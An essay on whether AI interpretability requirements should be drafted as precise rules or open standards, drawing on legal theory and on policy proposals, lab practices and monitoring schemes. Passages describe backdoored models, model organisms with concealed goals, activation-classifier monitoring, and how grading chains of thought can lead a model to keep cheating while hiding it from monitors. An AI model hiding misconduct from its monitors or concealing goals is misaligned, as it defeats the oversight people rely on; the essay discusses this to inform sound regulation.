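# Rules versus standards in drafting AI interpretability requirements

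## Rules, standards and what it means to understand a model

An interpretability requirement is a duty or pledge to have, or to show, some understanding of how an AI model produces its behaviour, as a condition of training, using or releasing it. Such requirements respond to the way these models are built. Engineers choose a large neural network's general design and training data, but they do not write out the steps it follows. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Developers can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes the most advanced systems as black boxes that even their developers cannot fully understand, and treats this as an obstacle to trusting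 them in military, intelligence and other high-stakes work.

Suppose a statute said only that no developer may release an advanced model without a sufficient understanding of it. A developer that had never looked into its model's workings would presumably be in breach, but it is hard to tell what else the statute forbids. One company might claim to comply because it had studied how its model does arithmetic, and another because it had tested its model for several months. A critic could reply that nobody sufficiently understands any such model, so every release is unlawful. The wording fits all of these readings, so someone has to settle how much understanding is enough, what "understanding" means, and who makes the final decision. Legal theory can help a good deal with the first and third questions, but a drafter has to turn to research on neural networks for the second.

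### When a law gets its content

Kaplow's widely cited economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. With a rule, lawmakers settle the content before people act. With a standard, an adjudicator (whoever has the authority to decide whether someone complied) supplies it afterwards. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) repeat the usual examples: a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour on expressways is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed there is a standard. Both may be meant to prevent accidents, but under the rule a driver can check the speedometer, while under the standard she has to guess what a court will later consider excessive. Kaplow cared about the timing chiefly because rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply.

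Whether a law is a rule or a standard depends on what people can know in advance, and its wording is only a rough guide to that. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compared a rule listing substances that nobody may release into the water supply with a standard banning the release of "hazardous" substances. If everyone knows that the adjudicator will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost as if it contained the study's results. Similarly, a clause that demanded "sufficient understanding" would come close to a rule if the regulator had already published the checklist it meant to use. Conversely, a duty to score at least 80 per cent on "an appropriate interpretability benchmark" contains a number but remains largely a standard, because nobody knows which benchmark is appropriate until the adjudicator picks one.

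Kaplow warned against confusing timing with how simple or complex a law is. He argued that adjudicators applying a standard do not consider everything they are free to consider, although commentators often assume they do and conclude that standards are subtle and rules crude. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties will not commission many expert studies and the court will not spend long on the matter. Tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a given taxpayer ought to pay. The second edition of the entry, Kaplow (2012), *General Characteristics of Rules*, still treats level of detail and timing as separate characteristics.

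If neural networks are very complicated, that supports detailed law, but it doesn't show that they are too complicated for rules, although people will be tempted to argue that it does. The detail can be set in advance by a rule or later, when a standard is applied. A rule could run to two hundred pages, with separate tests for separate kinds of model and use. A busy inspector could reduce a standard to checking whether the developer employs an interpretability team.

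Kaplow's scheme needs adjusting here because he wrote mainly about conduct that a court judges after it has happened, such as speeding or pollution. He noted that the analysis changes when the adjudicator rules on future conduct, as when an agency grants a licence, and that finer judgment is worth more there because the decision directly controls what happens next. A duty to show understanding before release looks much more like a licence than a speed limit. Under such a standard, the developer would learn what "sufficient" meant after it had paid to train the model but before the model reached the public, when people could still be protected.

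### Where general words go wrong

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that laws in any large group have to refer mainly to classes of persons, acts and things, because they cannot address each person and occasion separately. Classes defined in advance seldom match the purpose behind them exactly.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a guide dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover bears or pigs. A doorkeeper could fix both faults by ignoring the sign and judging each animal on its merits, but the sign would then be only a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even when its purpose supports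 a different decision. Any rule will therefore fit some cases badly, and better drafting can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Schauer also observed that one of the two faults is easier to correct than the other. Letting the guide dog in seems a smaller assertion of power than turning the bear away under a sign that bans only dogs, although he thought this impression depended on how one weighs wrongful official action against wrongful inaction. An interpretability rule that applied to every model above a certain amount of training computation would cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather and miss a small one that is good at designing pathogens. A regulator might waive the duty for the weather model without much protest, but extending it to a model that the text leaves out would invite a lawsuit.

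Hart's idea of open texture covers cases in which a rule's words do not settle whether it applies, unlike over-inclusion, where the words clearly apply and the result is bad. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car falls within the core of the rule, where it clearly applies, but bicycles and roller skates fall in what Hart called the penumbra of uncertainty around that core. No drafter can remove the penumbra entirely because, as Schauer put it, even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may meet a circumstance that nobody could have imagined when writing it. Scholars still disagree about exactly what Hart meant. Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* examines whether the law has an open texture of its own, in addition to the one the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had found in language generally.

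In his 1958 exchange with Hart, the American jurist Lon Fuller denied that words could settle even the easy cases. He imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller held that one could not know whether a ban on vehicles in the park covered the truck without consulting the ban's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replied that the example is puzzling only because the truck is plainly a vehicle. A bed of poppies would have raised no question. Words do carry meaning from one case to the next, and sometimes that meaning produces a silly result. Schauer added that the meaning can be set by the usage of a specialist community. "Bailment", for example, has a plain meaning among lawyers and hardly any outside the profession.

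If interpretability researchers had a settled technical use of "understanding", a statute could borrow it, and the core of the clause would be large. The Federation of American Scientists memo says that even standardised metrics for interpretability may be premature, which suggests that there is no such usage to borrow yet, so the clause would at first be mostly penumbra.

A vague term can still guide people. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends standards using the example of a "reasonable speed" statute that figured in a 1917 Ohio case, *State v. Schaeffer*. Such a statute requires drivers to work out what kind of driving suits the circumstances, which is a different sort of guidance from a posted speed limit. The defence is persuasive for drivers, who know roughly what makes a speed dangerous. Someone deciding whether she understands a neural network well enough has much less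 experience to draw on.

### Precision, legal force and the power to decide

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international legal arrangements by three properties. Obligation means that a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision means that its text defines unambiguously what they must or must not do. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party to interpret and apply the commitment, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. Treaties and declarations combine them in many ways, and a vague commitment can still be legally binding.

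Abbott and colleagues use "precise" to mean unambiguous, while Kaplow's encyclopedia entry uses "precision" to mean the number of distinctions a law draws. A flat speed limit of 55 miles per hour is very precise in the first sense but very coarse in the second. From here on, "precise" means unambiguous, and "detailed" means drawing many distinctions.

The examples below, all from Abbott and colleagues, show how freely the properties combine.

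| Instrument | Precise? | Legally binding? | Third party with authority to apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | No | Yes | Hardly |
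| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Moderately | No | Hardly |

The Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise, but its signatories made it explicitly non-binding. By contrast, the European competition rules and the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, are vague but bind every firm they cover, and courts have the power to apply them. Abbott and colleagues consider combining vague text with a strong interpreter a common and effective response to uncertainty. They also distinguish legal form from content, since a declaration without legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. They deliberately leave compliance out of their definitions so that researchers can investigate whether binding commitments are better kept.

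Interpretability commitments can differ in how precise they are, whether they are legally binding, and who judges compliance. A company might promise to publish, by a stated date, an account of how its model represents certain dangerous knowledge. That promise is precise, but it may not be legally binding, and the company itself judges whether it has kept it. A court-enforced statute requiring sufficient understanding would be vague but would bind every developer. If the same statute let each developer certify its own compliance, it would still be legally binding, but the party that wants to release the model would decide what the statute required. The choice of adjudicator matters under any law, but it matters most under a standard, because the adjudicator in effect decides what the law requires.

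Kaplow's distinction also applies to voluntary promises. He remarked that the economics of detailed and open-ended rules extends to contracts and the internal organisation of firms, where no legislature is involved.

### Looking inside a model and watching it from outside

A neural network turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Each input then produces its own intermediate results, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that cause it.

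The Federation of American Scientists memo borrows a comparison with magnetic resonance imaging from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The comparison conveys the idea of seeing inside a model but leaves out the work of testing what causes its behavior. For example, to study why a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher can record its activations while it reads many dangerous requests and many harmless ones, and look for a pattern that appears only with the dangerous ones. That pattern might be a by-product that influences nothing, so the researcher suppresses it and repeats the dangerous requests, then adds it artificially to harmless ones. If the model stops refusing the dangerous requests and starts refusing the harmless ones, that is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the refusals.

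Behavioural evidence, by contrast, comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. A behavioural tester would put the dangerous request in a thousand different wordings and count the refusals. The step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering also counts as behavioural evidence, since it is output. Behavioural tests directly measure the conduct that people worry about, but they can't cover every input. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour, can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Tests can also miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. According to the memo, developers can currently find these only by trying prompts. The memo expresses hope that internal methods will help with both problems. It also acknowledges that interpretability lags behind the growth of AI capabilities and has attracted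 sceptics, and that a safety strategy also needs behavioural evaluations and other controls.

Methods for examining a model's internals also need testing, and an ordinary model is poorly suited to this. If auditors find nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known defect, such as a concealed goal. They call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In an auditing game, a team that does not know the defect tries to find it, and the organisers can score the team's findings against the truth. The score is evidence of how well the method works, although a planted defect may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

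### Four meanings of "understanding"

A clause about understanding a model could refer to at least four different achievements.

Understanding a model could mean explaining one of its outputs by tracing the computations that led to it. This would be valuable after an accident, when investigators want to know why the model acted as it did. It would be a very weak condition of release, because a developer can choose an answer that is easy to trace, and a good explanation of one answer may reveal nothing about the next.

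A drafter with a specific danger in mind would more likely take "understanding a model" to mean finding a dangerous trait, such as a backdoor or a disposition to deceive users. The developer searches the model for the trait and reports what it found. The main difficulty is interpreting a clean report, which is only as reliable as the search behind it. Model organisms, which are models known to contain a defect, help because researchers can measure how often a search method finds it. A developer could meet this version of the duty while knowing almost nothing else about the network.

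Understanding a model could also mean predicting what it will do in new conditions. The developer states its predictions beforehand, and someone then checks them. This is perhaps closest to what a worried public wants, but drafters could overlook that the developer might manage it without looking inside the model at all. Medieval harbour towns had usable tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides. If behavioural testing alone can produce accurate forecasts, a clause that requires prediction is an interpretability requirement only if it also requires internal evidence. A reason to require such evidence is that knowledge of the mechanism is more likely to carry over to new conditions than patterns in past behaviour, which may fail just when conditions change most.

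The most demanding reading requires the developer to explain what every significant part of the network does and how the parts together produce the model's behaviour. No developer of an advanced model can do this. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a 2025 projection that even a reliable understanding of model internals could take another five to ten years. A legislature that made this reading a condition of release would therefore impose a moratorium on advanced models, even if it did not intend to.

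The hypothetical statute therefore forbids almost nothing on one reading of "understanding" and almost everything on another. The word "sufficient" does not help to choose between them, because it sets an amount and the four achievements differ in kind. For example, a developer might trace a hundred outputs in detail and still not know whether the model contains a backdoor.

Some proposals that look like interpretability requirements don't require any of the four kinds of understanding. The memo raises the possibility of making companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A company could fully comply by disclosing that it had tried and learned nothing. The memo goes further on government purchasing, proposing that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses and count a lack of understanding against a system. Agencies would then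 need a ranking of interpretability efforts, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard to define, and any ranking would have to favour one kind of understanding over the others. If a legislature requires "sufficient understanding" without defining it, the adjudicator has to decide which kind to favour and how much is enough.

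## The case for precise rules

A legislature could decide for itself which kind of understanding it wants and how much is enough, and publish the answer before anyone trains a model. One argument for doing so is that developers and regulators would know what the law requires. The stronger argument concerns who gets to decide, and under what pressure.

### Notice and proof

Korobkin explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) that under a rule, people with good legal advice can tell with reasonable certainty whether an action is lawful before they take it. This matters to an AI developer because some evidence about a model is hard to collect after training. If a rule requires auditors to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training, the developer can save them as it goes. If a standard instead requires "sufficient understanding", the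 developer may not learn that this includes comparing checkpoints until after it has deleted them.

A breach of a precise rule is also easier to prove. Suppose a clause requires the developer to give outside auditors the weights thirty days before release. The regulator can prove a violation by comparing the delivery date with the release date. If the clause instead required sufficient understanding of the model, the regulator would need expert witnesses, and the developer would hire its own. Korobkin adds that an adjudicator's mistake in applying a rule tends to be more obvious than a mistake in applying a standard, so an appeal is more likely to correct it.

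OpenAI uses both a rule and a standard in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It says that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models, the most advanced ones, without live internet access. It also says that it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An inspector could check the internet restriction by trying to reach an outside website from the training cluster. But she would have to redo OpenAI's judgement to check whether the protections were sufficient, and then explain why hers was better.

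People with a stake in a vague text also tend to read it in their own favour. In experiments Korobkin describes, people given the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they played. A company deciding just before a launch whether it understands its model well enough is in much the same position, and it could misjudge the matter without being dishonest. Adjudicators tend to overestimate how foreseeable an accident was after it has happened, so Korobkin suggests they may apply standards too harshly. Developers therefore also have a reason to want the requirements spelled out in advance.

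Cost is a weaker argument for rules here. According to Korobkin's analysis, the expense of writing a rule is most worthwhile when many similar disputes arise. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and two releases may have little in common.

### Who may make an exception

Schauer thought that people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability. He defended rules mainly as a way to allocate power among decision-makers, as he also did at book length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his example, a police officer may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour. She determines how fast each car was going, but not which speed is unlawful or who deserves to be excused. If her instructions were to "ensure safe driving", she would decide all of this herself.

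An official applying "sufficient understanding" to a new model would have the second officer's freedom, but would have to decide while a company with a lot of money at stake waited. The company might argue that its interpretability report, though incomplete, contains nothing alarming, and that a competitor will launch next week. Under a standard, the official has to answer that argument on its merits. If a rule requires a finished report, she can reply that she has no power to accept an unfinished one.

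One objection is that she may sometimes block a harmless model. Schauer answers with the example of a police officer who may not conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. In a case outside those exceptions, the officer becomes convinced that a dangerous criminal will otherwise go free. He may well be right, but Schauer would be reluctant to let him make the exception, because every officer who felt equally sure would have the same power. The goal is to make fewer mistakes in total, so a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one that produces ten, even if each of the six looks foolish on its own. Schauer adds that officials may underestimate how often they err, and that whoever designs the procedure can reasonably allow for this.

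Nobody has comparable figures for decisions about releasing AI models, so the argument depends on a prediction about how regulators would behave. Schauer didn't expect the comparison always to favour rules, and he had some sympathy for the view that people exaggerate the danger of official error and so overvalue rules that constrain the government. The argument is strongest where the pressure runs mostly in one direction, as it probably does when a finished, expensive model is waiting for approval.

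Schauer also argued that rules settle who has the authority to decide, whether or not they reduce mistakes. If Congress raised the minimum age for senators from the Constitution's thirty to thirty-five, it might choose a better number, but it would still be making a decision that did not belong to it. Similarly, a developer may know far more about its model than any regulator does, but this would not by itself entitle the developer to set the terms on which the public bears the risk.

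*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law, beginning with "Safety standards not set by developers alone." It says all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. It also criticizes how the government has used its discretion. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one class of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. This is an advocate's account, but it illustrates why equal treatment is hard to secure without a rule. If the criteria are secret, two companies with identical evidence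 cannot know that they will get the same answer, and neither can show that it was treated worse.

ARI proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum requirements for the safety framework each covered developer must publish. The framework would address five risk areas, including offensive hacking and loss of control over a model. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the danger and why those tests are adequate, and state the threshold at which it must respond and when it would notify the authorities. Developers would contribute expertise, but the regulator would make the final decision. ARI calls these requirements "standards", but those with precise wording would operate as rules because the regulator would publish them before examining anyone. A duty to explain why a test is adequate would still be a standard in the legal sense.

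ARI also separates the question of whether a developer follows its published framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private examiners help with the first question, because they would be checking conduct against a fixed text, but would never let them answer the second. Precise rules thus let a government delegate inspection without delegating policy. However, the thresholds in ARI's plan refer to a model's behaviour or evaluation results, so a rule about understanding a model's internals would be an addition to the plan.

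### Four kinds of interpretability rule

A drafter who wants such an addition has to decide what the rule will require. It could require a method of examining the model, a score, a particular test result, or a process that lets people examine the model. The clauses below are invented examples.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Could a legislature write it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Run classifiers on the model's activations whenever it uses tools during training. | Yes |
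| Score | Score at least 80 per cent on a named interpretability benchmark. | It could require developers to report a score, but a pass mark would be hard to defend. |
| Test result | Before release, auditors must find the planted defect in eight of ten model organisms. | Yes, but the numbers would be guesses. |
| Process | Give six outside researchers access to checkpoints for four months and publish their findings. | Yes |

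OpenAI already applies something close to the method rule to itself. It uses activation classifiers, which are programs that look for particular patterns in a model's activations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these classifiers inspect activity at every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. When a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches OpenAI's staff, they have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

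The 30-minute limit is precise, but somebody still has to judge which models the requirement covers, because it applies to "models of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). A rule that requires a particular method also ensures only that the method is used. For example, a classifier can recognise a warning pattern even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour.

The closest existing basis for a rule requiring scores is a set of datasets and code that OpenAI has released for measuring how well a monitor can detect misconduct by reading a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has added results for several models, going back to o3, to its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. A statute could require every developer to report results on the public parts of this suite, although some of the evaluations depend on private or restricted data.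 However, the suite tests written reasoning, so it would not show whether anyone understood the model's internals. The section on measurement discusses whether any score could show that.

A test-result rule could use the auditing games described earlier and require auditors to find, for example, eight of ten planted defects. Such a rule is attractive because auditors would have to succeed at a task. But a legislature has little basis for choosing eight over six or nine, and the difficulty would depend heavily on who planted the defects. A developer that made the model organisms itself could make the defects easy to find.

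The process rule is the easiest to write because companies are already agreeing to terms of this kind. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Another, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals. A legislature could write the numbers of people, months and reports into law almost unchanged.

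A process rule of this kind can require qualified people to look inside a model, but the developer complies even if those people learn very little. Apollo's terms partly address this, since its reports will list the questions it could not assess, and the public would at least learn how much remained unexplained. Legislatures can now write good rules about effort, access and disclosure, but rules requiring that a model be understood would depend on numbers that nobody can yet justify.

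### A bright line for graders

A process rule can also prohibit a training practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader also reads the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before answering, and deducts points whenever it mentions a plan to cheat. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it, in which case the people who monitor its reasoning lose their warning.

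In guidelines released on 29 September 2026, OpenAI stated that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a bright-line rule, one that leaves almost no room for interpretation. An inspector could check what text the training software sent to the grader, without having to ask how much the grader relied on the reasoning or whether the developer had good intentions. The guidelines are voluntary and cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI expects them to change, though it is working on a framework to codify them.

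OpenAI published an analysis of training in which graders accidentally scored chains of thought, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses that analysis from outside. Whether graders had seen the reasoning was a matter of fact, but it took a separate investigation to assess whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors. OpenAI presented evidence that it had not, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. If they are right, the rule against grading chains of thought was over-inclusive in this case, because it prohibited training that did no detectable damage. A defender of rules would accept this because a regulator can detect a breach much more reliably than the damage.

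A developer could obey this rule by keeping every grader away from every chain of thought, yet never examine the model's activations. A chain of thought is still only behavioural evidence, and it may leave out what matters, as OpenAI acknowledges when it contrasts a model that states its intention to cheat with one that omits it. The rule protects a valuable source of evidence, but a drafter who wants someone to inspect the model's internals has to require that separately.

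### The training-compute threshold

Under the best-known precise rule in AI law, the amount of computation used to train a model determines which models or developers the law covers. The rule does not concern understanding of the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The higher figure had already appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

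The threshold has made coverage easy to determine. Developers can measure training computation, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. Capabilities are much harder to measure, and usually nobody can measure them until the model exists. The institute points out, however, that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

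That proxy has become less reliable over time. In 2024 the most capable models had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the leading models could already exceed the European threshold, but none reached the American one. This was partly intentional, since the higher threshold was meant to mark a step into unknown territory. By 2026, according to ARI, the largest training runs were reaching or exceeding 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, and the rule becomes over-inclusive. Better algorithms make it under-inclusive, because they allow a dangerous model to stay below the threshold.

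Two drafts of SB 1047 responded to these opposite risks. The May 2024 version also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught newer, more efficient models but required a harder judgement about performance. The final version dropped this test and instead required that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that had become cheap to train. ARI similarly proposes covering a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

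Lawmakers can also let someone else change the number. The AI Act authorises the European Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. ARI proposes that the American regulator review the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities. To amend a regulation, an American agency must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to them. The Institute for Law & AI reports that this takes several months to several years, and that White House review of significant regulations typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline, and an agency can skip steps for good cause.

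A regulator may need to change what a rule measures as well as the number it sets. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the institute's judgement, ineffective at best. A statute that let an agency adjust only the amount of computation could leave it powerless if that measure became obsolete. The risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An interpretability rule should therefore explicitly allow the regulator to replace the required method or benchmark as well as its pass mark.

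### Keeping to the letter

The main objection to precise rules is that people can obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night. A reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from his sleeping neighbour. He could easily close the window or wear headphones, but the rule gives him no reason to, and it may even encourage others to turn their music up to the limit.

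An AI developer could evade precise rules in similar ways. If required to run activation classifiers, it could choose ones that rarely raise an alarm. If required to keep graders away from the chain of thought, it could comply throughout reinforcement learning, then train the model further on transcripts selected because their reasoning looks innocent. The rule would not cover this, although the effect on the model might be much the same. A required benchmark score would give developers a reason to raise the score by the easiest means, whether or not they understood the model any better. Under a standard, an adjudicator could treat all of this as evasion.

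Defenders of rules can reply that a gap in a rule is at least visible. Everyone can read the text, see how a developer has evaded it, and propose a better one. After public debate over the wording, the legislature or regulator can close the gap for all developers at once. By contrast, when an official applies a standard too generously, the mistake may lie in a single unexplained approval that outsiders cannot identify. The reply is convincing where evasion comes to light and does limited harm in the meantime, but it is much weaker where one badly understood model could cause a catastrophe before the amendment takes effect.

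ARI accepts that fixed requirements may not cover a particular danger and that regulators may revise them too slowly. It would therefore let senior federal officials halt a dangerous activity at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This emergency power is a standard, limited by precise rules about who may use it and for how long.

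ARI's plan would also make some amendments harder than others. Its regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science advanced, but could never lower the public's margin of safety below that of the previous cycle. This limit would protect the rules from industry pressure, which was a large part of the reason for having them, but it could also protect a bad rule. If a required interpretability method revealed nothing useful, the regulator would have to show that dropping it left the public no less safe, and the developers best placed to supply that evidence would be the ones who wanted to stop paying for the method.

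## The case for an open standard

A legislature that cannot yet justify specific numbers in a rule about how well a model must be understood could impose the duty as a standard and let an adjudicator settle the numbers for each model. Critics reply that this only postpones the hard part, but defenders of standards can accept that, because postponing it may take less work and may produce a better answer.

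### How many cases a rule needs

A simple calculation shows how many cases it takes before Kaplow's trade-off between writing costs and application costs favours a rule. Suppose that writing a detailed interpretability rule costs 10 units, mostly for research and hearings, and that writing a standard costs 2. Applying the rule to one model costs 0.1, because an inspector only has to check a few facts. Applying the standard costs 0.5, because both sides need experts. These figures are purely illustrative. After n applications, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1n and the standard 2 + 0.5n, and the totals are equal when

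n = (10 − 2) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 20.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 27 |

Suppose that about a dozen companies develop frontier models and that each makes one major release a year. The rule would then take twenty months to break even. If interpretability methods change so quickly that lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every year, each version would be replaced before then. Drafting three versions and applying them 36 times over three years would cost 33.6 units, compared with 20 for a standard that needed no rewriting.

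The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If each company made two major releases a year, the rule would cost 37.2 units over three years and the standard 38. Rewriting a rule may also cost less than writing the first version, especially if only a pass mark has to change. And applications outnumber the cases that reach a regulator, because Kaplow also counts the cost to people who must interpret the law before they act. A developer's lawyers apply the clause whenever they advise on a planned model, even one the company later abandons. The small number of developers therefore favors standards less than it first appears to, and much depends on how long a rule would remain useful.

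The calculation also leaves out the harm that the law is supposed to prevent. Kaplow argued that when it costs people less to find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to do it. Better compliance could easily matter more than any saving on drafting, since one dangerous release might do more damage than all these costs combined. But it favours a rule only if the rule's content is good. If a rule clearly required a worthless method, developers would consistently use that method.

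The legal scholar Eric Posner raised a more basic objection to this kind of calculation in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature would have to estimate the costs of writing and enforcing each, the price of legal advice, the likely harm, and the probability of an accident when people know the law and when they don't. If it held hearings thorough enough to get these numbers, it would also learn what the law should require, and it might as well enact a rule. If it relied on rough guesses instead, it would need some reason to think guessing was cheaper, which is another question of the same kind. Posner did not think this problem ruled out economic analysis in general, but he found it especially troublesome here. He added that real legislatures mostly imitate earlier law.

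Posner asks why lawmakers would know enough to choose the form of a law but not enough to choose its content. Interpretability may be a case where lawmakers are in that position. A legislator can learn from a few experts that methods are changing and that nobody agrees on a measure, without learning which method will win. That is a reason to expect any rule to become outdated quickly, even if nobody can calculate the break-even point.

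### What only the developer knows

Kaplow's comparison treats the cost of complying with the law as public information. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. Its example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. Extra capital makes the financial system safer, but each bank knows better than the regulator what holding it would cost. The regulator wants a bank to hold extra capital only if the added safety is worth the cost, but it has to set one requirement for all the banks.

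A regulator that writes a rule must guess at the costs and set the requirement before the banks act. With a standard, it can tell them to take "due care" and then watch what they do. If most of them raise their capital, the regulator can infer that doing so is fairly cheap and make it the requirement. An AI regulator could learn in the same way. It may have little idea what it costs to search a large model for hidden goals, but if nine out of twelve developers searched thoroughly, the other three would find it hard to claim that it was too expensive.

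However, a large firm can see that the regulator is watching. Suppose an internal audit is worth 10 units to the public and costs a developer 4 if it prepares from the start of training. If it doesn't prepare, it has to repeat part of the training, which raises the cost to 12. The regulator would have required the audit at a cost of 4, but at 12 the audit costs more than it is worth, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will excuse the developer. A developer that foresees this has a reason not to prepare. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a strict standard may lack credibility here, and that the regulator does better to announce a rule first.

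This adds to the earlier worry about an official facing a finished, expensive model, because the result can be bad even if the official doesn't give in to pressure. The regulator in this example makes the best decision available at the time, but the developer has controlled the options.

In an industry with many small firms, no single firm can shift the requirement by holding back, and the regulator can often learn enough to justify the correction costs that some firms incur. Frontier AI lies between the two cases because it has several developers, each large enough to affect what looks normal. Kotowski and colleagues find that standards are relatively more attractive when compliance costs are very uncertain and late corrections are cheap. Interpretability work probably meets the first condition but often not the second. A drafter could therefore use a rule for whatever developers cannot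 recover later, such as saved checkpoints, and a standard for what the analysis of those checkpoints must establish.

The model assumes that the regulator knows how much the public gains from greater care and enforces rules perfectly. An AI regulator would also be unsure how much an audit improves safety. Developers' spending would not settle the question, since they might all pay for a popular method that finds nothing.

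Economists often prefer to avoid choosing between rules and standards by charging firms for the harm they cause and letting each decide how careful to be. Kotowski and colleagues point out that such liability may fail when a disaster would cost far more than the firm could pay. The same problem would arise with an AI catastrophe.

### Requiring a strong argument

A standard for AI can be more specific than a single vague adjective. It could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. The developer chooses the evidence and explains how it supports the conclusion, and the adjudicator decides whether the argument is good enough.

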